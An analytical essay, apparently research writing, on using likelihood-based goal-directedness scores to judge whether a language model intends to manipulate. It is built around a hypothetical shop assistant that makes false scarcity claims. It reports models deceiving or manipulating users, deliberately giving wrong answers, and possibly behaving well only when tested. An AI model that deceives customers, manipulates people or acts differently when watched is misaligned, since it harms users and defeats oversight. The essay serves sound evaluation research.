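The statistician I. J. Good defined the weight of evidence as the change in a hypothesis's log-odds. He showed that it is the only measure, up to a constant, that has a few reasonable properties, as *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) explains. One of these properties is that successive pieces of evidence add up:

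log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ [ ln π_β(d | h) − ln π_ref(d | h) ]

If the researchers initially think there is a 1% chance that the assistant seeks sales, the odds are 1 to 99. Ten typical replies add 5.1 nats to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 165 and raises the probability to 63%. If the assistant talks like the reference policy, each reply subtracts 0.37 nats on average.

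As before, β must come from replies other than those being scored. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the ratio remains valid evidence if each prediction uses only earlier data, but that methods tuned to the complete data generally lose this property.

### Hypotheses that nobody supplied

The calculation compares only the hypotheses the researchers thought of. Suppose the assistant learned from transcripts of human salespeople who made the false claim half the time. The hypothesis that it is imitating them predicts exactly the same replies as the hypothesis that it is seeking sales, so no number of these replies can favour one over the other.

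For example, researchers might start with a 1% probability that the assistant seeks sales, 9% that it imitates pushy salespeople and 90% that it talks like the reference policy. Twenty typical replies raise the odds of each of the first two hypotheses against the third by a factor of about 27,000. This practically rules out the reference policy, but the probability that the assistant seeks sales only rises to 10%. If the researchers had overlooked imitation and given the reference policy the other 99%, they would have calculated a 99.6% probability that the assistant seeks sales.

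*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, a study of brain wiring, tested what happens when the true hypothesis is missing. Researchers generated a wiring diagram from one model and then left that model out of the comparison. The probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, and almost all the models with zero probability were the ones least like the true model. So a high probability may only mean that a hypothesis is the closest one on the list, while a probability near zero is better evidence that a hypothesis is wrong.

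Arghal and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who showed that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that it generalises perfectly to new environments, and that researchers can observe everything and design the environments themselves. No chatbot meets the first two conditions. Experiments that change the effects of a chatbot's replies can still help, because a chatbot that imitates and one that seeks sales may then behave differently.

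### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is pursuing a goal by comparing two large families of hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done to its next action. An *agent* chooses actions because they serve a utility function. Each family starts with a probability of 50%. Within a family, each hypothesis has a *prior*, its weight before any data, and the family's prediction is the weighted average of its members' predictions. The probability that the system is an agent is then

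P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [ P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices) ]

In the ideal version, the devices are all possible computer programs, and a program that takes ℓ bits to write has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, which favours simple rules. Utility functions can have the same kind of prior. But some of the programs are planners that work out how to reach a goal, so the device family can imitate any agent by using a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. If the planner takes 20 bits, the evidence for an agent can never exceed about a million to one.

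Also penalising programs that take a long time to run can weaken this limit, since planning is slow. But the agent family's planning time isn't penalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on utility functions, to 2^−2ℓ.

Their agents also make mistakes. An agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks randomly among the rest. Nobody knows ε in advance, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. If there is always a single best action, the probability of a particular sequence of T actions, k of them the best, is

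1 / [ (T + 1) · C(T, k) · (n − 1)^(T − k) ]

where n is the number of available actions and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T actions were best. With four actions, ten perfect moves in a row have a probability of 1/11, or 9%. A sequence with one mistake has a probability of 1/330, or 0.3%. For a uniform guesser, either sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

This model treats all mistakes as equally bad, unlike a soft-optimal policy. It would suit the CliffWorld agents, but would suit the sales assistant less well if the assistant's second choice is usually the second-best reply.

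Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Devices responded only to the triangle's last move and to what was directly in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible tables of responses. In the results below, the middle columns give minus the log-probability of the path in nats, so lower values mean a more probable path. The probabilities in the last column are calculated from these values.

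| Path | Devices | Agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 99.999% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents can't change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | almost 0 |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 100% |
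| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The path that heads for two balloons shows how much the result depends on the hypotheses supplied. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the evidence favours a device by 28 nats. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the evidence from the same path favours an agent by 34 nats. Allowing switches could likewise change the verdict from "device" to "agent" for a chatbot that first tries to reassure a customer and then tries to sell.

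In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues found that a simple reflex explained its path better than wanting a balloon did. They admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the test didn't compare the reflex with that explanation.

Applying their formulas to the sales assistant shows how much the priors matter. Suppose the assistant has three types of reply and makes the false claim to all 100 hesitant customers. The device family from the experiment allows any mixture of replies, so the probability of this behaviour under that family is 1/5,151. Its probability is 1/101 under an agent that seeks sales, which makes the assistant 98% likely to be an agent. Suppose instead that the devices are three simple habits, one for each reply, and the agents have three possible goals,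 each served by a different reply. If both families make mistakes in the same way, the assistant is 50% likely to be an agent. The second answer seems more reasonable, because nothing in these replies distinguishes a goal from a habit.

It helps to compare the sales hypothesis with many simple rules, such as "mention stock whenever the customer hesitates". Researchers could generate these rules with the method from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), which searches over scripts instead of goals. A language model writes short programs that might explain someone's behaviour, and the method weights each program by how well it predicts what the person did.

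MEG doesn't need a prior for each goal and rule, but its score depends on the baseline. The two measures also capture different things. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, even though both families predict it worse than a uniform guess would (138.6 nats). Its MEG would be close to zero for any of the balloons, which describes the path better. But the device family can learn a system's habits from its earlier behavior, so it is a stricter comparison than uniform chance for an assistant that repeats itself.

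### Weak tendencies with strong evidence

In the grid, the triangle that wandered to the blue balloon provided more evidence of being an agent (11.5 nats) than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon (6.9 nats). Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was harder to reach, which made up for the inefficient route. The probability measures confidence that a system has a goal, so a less efficient system can easily get a higher probability.

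The difference matters even more in long conversations. Suppose an assistant scores 0.05 nats per turn for seeking sales. In the shop, this means that it makes the false claim in about 21% of its replies, when ordinary speech has 10%. Researchers who start with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would get the following results from an average run:

| Turns | Total evidence (nats) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it seeks sales |
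|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 13% |
| 400 | 20 | 485 million to 1 | 99.9998% |

The assistant's tendency is equally weak in all three rows. Polson and colleagues prove that the average number of turns needed to reach a given likelihood ratio is roughly the ratio's logarithm divided by the evidence per turn. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 takes about 138 turns for this assistant and 14 for the one that makes the claim half the time. Anyone who reports a total should therefore also give the average per turn and the number of turns.

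An average per turn can hide a strong effect that occurs in only a few turns. If only five turns in a hundred give the assistant a chance to influence the sale, and it scores 1 nat on each of them and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.05 nats. Researchers should calculate a separate average for the turns where the choice of reply can affect the outcome. They could also report the change in plain terms, as a rise in the rate of false claims from 10% to 21%.

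Individual runs vary widely. After 100 turns, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.5 nats, so the probability is 0.5% after a run one standard deviation below average and about 83% after a run one standard deviation above. The turns may also be less independent than they look. If the assistant settles on a sales style at the start of each conversation and keeps to it for ten turns, 100 turns contain only ten independent choices, and adding the scores as if there were 100 would greatly overstate the evidence.

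Near certainty is also suspicious when both hypotheses are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a model in which a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong, but each toss still multiplies the odds by four in favor of one or the other. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses is ordinary, yet it produces odds of about a million to one. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) uses the same effect to explain why biologists often get implausibly high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees.

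An assistant that makes the false claim in 15% of its replies, about midway between the reference policy's 10% and the forecast's 21%, would also provide almost no evidence either way on average. But after 400 turns, the total evidence is typically about 6 nats from zero, or odds of about 400 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other.

### Setting a cut-off

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a fixed cut-off, such as a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats. Polson and colleagues describe a limit on false alarms. If the assistant talks like the reference policy, the probability that the ratio ever reaches a cut-off c is at most 1/c, however long the researchers watch and whenever they decide to stop. With a cut-off of 1,000, at most one such assistant in a thousand would ever be flagged.

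The guarantee depends on the reference policy being right. Suppose 18% of claims in ordinary speech are false, but the researchers put the figure at 10%. If they test for the 21% tendency, an ordinary assistant will seem to provide 0.027 nats of evidence per turn and will pass the cut-off after about 250 turns. The guarantee also doesn't cover assistants that merely imitate salespeople.

Forensic scientists face similar errors. A fingerprint may match only one person in a million by chance, but *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) also accounts for possible laboratory mistakes and uncertainty about the reference population. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an error in the user model or the coding makes the assistant's ordinary speech look like selling. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed about 100 to 1. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability is at most about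 9%, even after 400 turns.

Researchers can avoid choosing an arbitrary cut-off by basing it on known cases. For example, they could score some assistants that pursue sales and some that don't, then choose the value that best separates the two groups. Models with known training incentives are the obvious candidates, but a model trained with an incentive may not have the corresponding goal. Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception, researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either deceptive or honest.

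One example shows how a model's behaviour can be mislabelled. A test asks the model a biology question, tells it that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and instructs it to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like deception. But it then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was almost certainly not trying to deceive the user.

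Smith and colleagues think a current model's written reasoning can provide a sound label when it clearly states an intent to deceive. However, a cut-off based on these cases may miss models that deceive without writing down their intent. Smith and colleagues also warn that a test designed for one model may not work for another.

A third approach starts from the costs of mistakes. Polson and colleagues give the rule that minimises the expected cost, which is to flag the assistant when the likelihood ratio is at least

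c* = (P(no goal) / P(goal)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a prior of 1%, the first factor is 99. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case, the cut-off is 990, or 6.9 nats, and an assistant that reaches it is at least 91% likely to have the goal. If the only consequence is a closer look at the transcripts, a miss might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off then falls to 9.9, or 2.3 nats, and a probability of 9% is enough. The same evidence can therefore justify an investigation but not an accusation. This seems the best of the three approaches because it makes explicit the prior and how bad each error is, although people will disagree about both.

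### Most flagged models may be innocent

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few models have the goal. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models pursue sales by misleading customers, and a cut-off catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the goal | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 models without it | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or 15%, have the goal. Among models also flagged by a second, equally accurate test, this would rise to 77%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Repeating the first test on new conversations wouldn't produce the same increase if the user model causes the false positives.

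These rates also apply only to the target and reply types the researchers measured. An assistant that doubles its use of a reply scores about 0.004 nats if that reply makes up 1% of ordinary speech, 0.044 if it makes up 10%, and 0.335 if it makes up 40%. A cut-off of 0.05 nats would flag only the last case, although the first may be the most worrying if the rare reply is a serious lie.

The way coders categorize replies can completely hide a change in behavior. Suppose 20% of ordinary replies mention stock truthfully and 10% mention it falsely, while an assistant mentions it truthfully in 10% of replies and falsely in 20%. If the coders have a single category for mentioning stock, the assistant scores zero. If they separate true from false mentions, it may score well above zero. Researchers therefore need to set a new cut-off whenever they change the target, the reference policy or the coding.

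As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a lack of evidence for a goal does not necessarily mean that there is no goal, so a low score doesn't rule one out either. In the example above, 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have the goal, so passing lowers the probability that a model has it from 1% to 0.1%. But if the test detected only 30% of the models with the goal, passing would lower that probability only to 0.7%. The detection rate may be lowest for the most capable models because, as Smith and colleagues note, a model that recognises a test could act helpfully during it and behave differently once deployed.

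## Whether a score can justify saying that a model intended to manipulate

Suppose researchers are 99% sure that the shop's assistant pursues sales, which is a pattern across many replies. If they write that it intended to manipulate a customer who bought a coat, they are making a claim about one reply. They are also claiming that the assistant knew what that reply would do and influenced her in a way an honest salesperson would not.

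### Formal conditions for intent

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the probabilities it gives to different accounts of how the world works and the utility it assigns to each outcome. The agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. Roughly, it intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues use.

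Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mainly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It could observe or infer the result.
- It foresaw that its action could cause the result.
- It aimed at the result.

The aim can be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that the agent had another option it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

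Both accounts require that the assistant had alternative actions available, and sampling its replies usually shows that it did. An assistant that makes the false scarcity claim half the time could clearly have replied differently. Alternatives are harder to establish if a system prompt orders the assistant to make the claim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who acts at gunpoint, and conclude that the answer depends on whether we count refusing as an available action. For a chatbot, researchers can at least check whether it ever refuses such an order.

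The score is much less informative about foresight. Both accounts depend on what the agent expects, whereas researchers calculate the score from how customers actually respond. An assistant that honestly repeats a stock figure from a faulty database to hesitant customers can therefore score as high as one that gives them the same figure knowing the warehouse is full.

Ashton explains that courts ask what the accused foresaw, and usually have to infer it from what the accused did and said. Foresight should be easier to establish for algorithms because people can look inside them, although some algorithms learn which actions are rewarded without predicting the results. Carroll and colleagues are less hopeful about language models, whose expectations about the world are mostly implicit. To find out what a model expects, researchers would have to change the stock figure in the prompt, read the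 model's reasoning or probe its activations.

The civil wrong of deceit requires a statement of fact, knowledge that it is false, an intention that the other person act on it, and harm to that person when they do. A score for how strongly a model seeks sales is relevant only to the intention that the customer act on the statement.

The score is most useful for assessing what the agent wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the agent's utilities as given, but nobody can read them directly off a language model. MEG offers a way to test a proposed utility function against behaviour. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention assumes that an agent always takes the action it expects to be best. The shop's assistant chooses weaker replies half the time. If it values only sales and knows how well each reply sells, the definition implies that it gave the weaker replies unintentionally.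 The definition would have to allow for soft-optimal choices before anyone could apply it to this assistant.

The remaining condition is that the assistant made the claim *because* of its effect. Ashton's implicit aim is a weak form of this requirement. A single false claim meets it if the assistant knew that the warehouse was full and could have given plain facts, which are less likely to mislead. Intent under this definition therefore doesn't require a high score, since an assistant that makes such claims no more often than ordinary speakers do has a reference-relative score of zero but still meets the requirement every time it knowingly makes one.

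Ashton defends the condition by arguing that courts already reason this way. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But taken literally, the condition counts many side effects as aims. A patient who has a tooth pulled would have had less pain that day by staying home, so the pain would count as an aim, although Ashton treats it as a side effect. MEG is stricter because it requires the assistant's choices to follow their results across many situations. The experiments that change or guarantee an outcome test the reason for a choice more directly than either the condition or MEG does.

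### Side effects that still count as intended

Even if researchers show that the customer's false belief was only a side effect, the law may not excuse it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who bombs a plane to collect the insurance. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, like Ward and colleagues', treats the passengers' deaths as unintended. An English court can still convict him of murder, because he knew the passengers were virtually certain to die if the bomb went off. This is called indirect or *oblique intent*.

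In the simplified shop, 90% of customers who read the false claim believe that stock is low. Among those who then buy, 0.9 × 0.65 / 0.6 = 97.5% believe it. Ashton would use the higher figure if it helps to establish intent, since a bomber shouldn't escape blame because his bomb was unreliable. If a court accepted 97.5% as virtually certain, an assistant that knew these numbers and aimed for the sale would obliquely intend the belief, regardless of its score for seeking that belief.

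Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how researchers choose the variables in their causal model. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching the five. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the person who diverted the trolley counts as intending the hit but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, they count as intending the death too.

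The same ambiguity affects the assistant. The sale depends on the customer believing that stock is low, whether or not it is. If a model has separate variables for the belief and its falsehood, the assistant intends the belief and the falsehood is a side effect, but if a single variable represents holding a false belief, the assistant intends the deception. The shop and a regulator could therefore apply the same definition correctly to different models and disagree about whether the assistant intended to deceive.

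Goal-directedness scores have this problem too, because the belief that only two coats are left is always false when the warehouse is full. Researchers could add conversations in which only two coats really are left. An assistant whose goal is to give customers a false belief would have no reason to mention stock in these conversations, while one whose goal is just to make them hurry would mention it as often as before. Most people would still call the second assistant dishonest.

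### Whether a language model can have intentions

Even if the evidence meets all the conditions in one of these definitions, some philosophers would still deny that the assistant intended anything, because they disagree about what an intention is.

Dennett was an *interpretationist*, meaning he thought that a system has an intention if and only if attributing that intention explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge an explanation by how accurately it predicts, how wide a range of circumstances it applies to, and how easy its predictions are to work out. A good explanation does well enough on these criteria taken together, and what counts as well enough may depend on what other explanations are available.

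MEG measures how accurately a goal predicts behaviour, and testing on new kinds of conversation gives some idea of how widely those predictions hold. The score doesn't reflect how easy the predictions are to work out, which is another reason to compare a goal with simple rules. Lederman and Mahowald make this comparison for ELIZA, an early chatbot. Even if ELIZA convinced someone for an hour that it had a mind, treating it as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better, so on an interpretationist view it has no beliefs or desires. If a goal explains the shop assistant's behaviour better than any such rule, an interpretationist can conclude that the assistant has that goal.

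Interpretationists also judge a system's behaviour as a whole. People have intentions even though intentions don't explain their shivering or their slips of the tongue. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can reasonably argue that language models have intentions in general. Even if they do, a particular false claim about stock could be unintentional, like a slip of the tongue.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) looks for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and finds strong evidence for the representations. One example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can edit such activations and check whether the model's moves change accordingly, which would show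 that the model uses the information.

Goldstein and Levinstein assess dispositions by asking whether a model's outputs are stable enough for a goal to be their best explanation. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. A MEG score that stays high when researchers reword the conversations would be evidence of this stability, but it would not establish that the model has the relevant internal representations. To test for those, researchers could look for a representation of what the customer believes about stock, and edit it to see whether the assistant stops making the claim.

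Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the inference from a score to an intention to manipulate. They argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions. For example, "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which the speaker had in mind. A language model turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number in both cases. Its training only rewards predicting tokens, so they argue that if it has any intention, it intends to predict the next token.

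If they are right, no score could show that the assistant intended to tell the customer something false. "Only two left" would not even be a statement, though she could still take it as one and buy the coat.

Parts of this argument seem weak. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a word starts with the same vector everywhere, but each layer of the network updates that vector using the surrounding text, so the model can represent the two kinds of bat differently. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it came to represent the board. Besides learning to predict text, some models are rewarded for gaining a user's approval, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Finally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss intentions to communicate, but a system might lack these and still choose its outputs for their effect on sales, as a pricing algorithm does.

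### From degrees to an outright claim

Despite its "if and only if", the interpretationist's criterion draws no sharp line between having an intention and lacking one, because "sufficiently well" is a matter of degree. Wanting coffee clearly explains why someone buys a cup, and wanting to fall is clearly a poor explanation of why an apple drops. For cases in between, the theory doesn't determine how many nats are enough. An interpretationist can accept this and say that some systems neither clearly have an intention nor clearly lack it, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

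Applying a threshold to the score can also attribute conflicting intentions to a model. Ashton mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent. Someone in London may want to fly to both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but can't intend to do both. Suppose that an assistant urges 45% of hesitant customers to buy today and another 45% to wait until tomorrow, while ordinary speakers do each 10% of the time. If both kinds of urging are equally effective, the assistant scores 0.41 nats for each aim. A threshold of 0.3 nats would attribute both intentions to it, although no customer can both buy today and wait. The assistant may well have one aim in some conversations and the other in the rest, but an average over conversations doesn't show which aim it had in a particular one.

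To accuse the assistant of manipulating a particular customer, researchers therefore also need to estimate the chance that the pursuit of sales accounts for what it told her. Suppose the assistant makes the false scarcity claim to 50 of 100 hesitant customers, and ordinary habits of speech would have produced 10 of those claims anyway. If the pursuit of sales accounts for the other 40, there is an 80% chance that it accounts for any particular claim. Researchers who consider 80% high enough would say that the assistant misled each of the 50 customers to make a sale, and would expect to be wrong about 10 of them.

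Philosophers call this difficulty the *lottery problem*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If 99% confidence is enough to believe something outright, one should believe that each ticket will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which one knows to be false. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery recreates the problem.

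One response is to give up the principle that we should believe whatever follows from our beliefs taken together. A regulator could then accept each of the 50 accusations without claiming that all of them are true. Another response is that statistics alone never justify outright belief. Most people wouldn't say "your ticket has lost" before the draw, however large the lottery. On this view, the regulator needs evidence about the particular reply, such as reasoning in which the assistant planned to hurry this customer, although that reasoning may be unfaithful.

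The comparison with a lottery assumes that there is a fact about which 10 claims came from habit, just as there is a fact about which ticket wins. Someone who looks for intentions in a model's internal states can accept this. An interpretationist may deny it, because the same pattern of behaviour might fit several ways of dividing up the claims. In either case, the score better supports the general claim that the assistant makes false scarcity claims five times as often as ordinary speakers do, and mainly when doing so helps to make a sale.

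### Honest persuasion can score just as high

Suppose another shop's assistant never lies. It offers hesitant customers a real discount in half its replies, compared with 10% in ordinary speech, and otherwise gives facts and comparisons. If the discount sells as well as the false scarcity claim, this assistant also scores 0.511 nats for seeking sales, which means it pursues sales as strongly as the assistant that deceives customers.

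To show manipulation, researchers also need evidence of how the influence works, such as covertness or signs that it bypasses the customer's reasoning. The simplest way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they noticed what the system was doing. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand the system and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes, and suggest measuring how well people understand the system as a rough substitute.

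In an experiment, researchers could tell half of the customers that the assistant often says stock is low to encourage sales. If saying that stock is low then stops working on those customers, its effect depended on their not knowing this. An honest discount should work about as well after the assistant explains the reason for it.

This would show that the influence was covert, but not that the assistant wanted it to be. Definitions based on intentional covert influence seem to require both. Researchers could then treat the customer's failure to notice the influence as a separate target, and give the assistant a choice between replies that sell equally well but differ in how easy the influence is to notice. An assistant that prefers the less obvious replies would score above zero for seeking to go unnoticed.

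### Defining manipulation without intent

In 2021, Kenton and co-authors proposed a definition of manipulation for language agents that avoids these difficulties by leaving out intent. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, the person's response has to benefit the system, and the signs of harm include bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state and repercussions for the person. Kenton and co-authors admit that the definition is broad. It might cover a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions.

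*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measures a model's manipulative techniques and its effects on people. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, discussed it with the model for at least five turns, and gave their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

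The model always had a hidden goal of moving participants towards one side. One prompt told it to use manipulative techniques, and another told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, and false urgency or scarcity. These appeared in 30.3% of replies with the manipulative prompt and 8.8% with the other prompt.

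The effects on participants did not follow the same pattern. The table lists the statistically significant differences:

| Topic | Compared with the information cards | Manipulative prompt compared with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both prompts had more effect on three of the four measures | No difference |
| Investments | Both prompts had more effect on three of the four measures | Strengthened more people's existing opinions |
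| Health supplements | The manipulative prompt reversed more opinions; the other prompt strengthened fewer | Reversed more opinions |

In the policy conversations, one prompt produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but there was no detectable difference in influence. A score for changing people's opinions might therefore be similar for both prompts, much as it is for the lying and honest sales assistants.

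People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their environment. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

The 8.8% figure can't show how much manipulation the hidden goal caused because the study had no condition in which Gemini discussed the same policies without a goal. Gemini's behavior in that condition would have served as the reference policy. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* undermining someone's ability to reason, but they count techniques without testing whether the model used them deliberately.

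European law also mixes the two approaches. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator can rely on the effect without proving an objective. But unless a technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive to fall under this ban, which seems to make purpose a requirement after all. The ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so it probably doesn't cover a false claim that makes someone buy a coat.

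Leaving out intent seems the better approach for deciding whether to stop a harmful practice. A regulator can stop the false stock claims whether the assistant seeks sales, imitates advertising or follows its prompt, and customers have the same protection even if language models turn out to have no intentions.

Whether false scarcity claims are a habit or serve a goal matters mainly for predicting what the assistant will do after training. If they are only a habit, training the assistant not to make them should solve the problem. If the assistant is pursuing sales, it may find another tactic, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did when it stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. A goal-directedness score can help distinguish these cases, whether or not anyone calls the goal an intention.

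Some offences are also defined by intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. Ashton warns that such offences are hard to prosecute if nobody can say what an algorithm intends, and that this further protects the algorithm's owner.

Evidence about an algorithm's goals can also be relevant to what its owner knew. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. If a shop sees evidence that its assistant makes false claims about stock mainly where they increase sales, and leaves the assistant running, the shop would struggle to argue that the deception was an accident.
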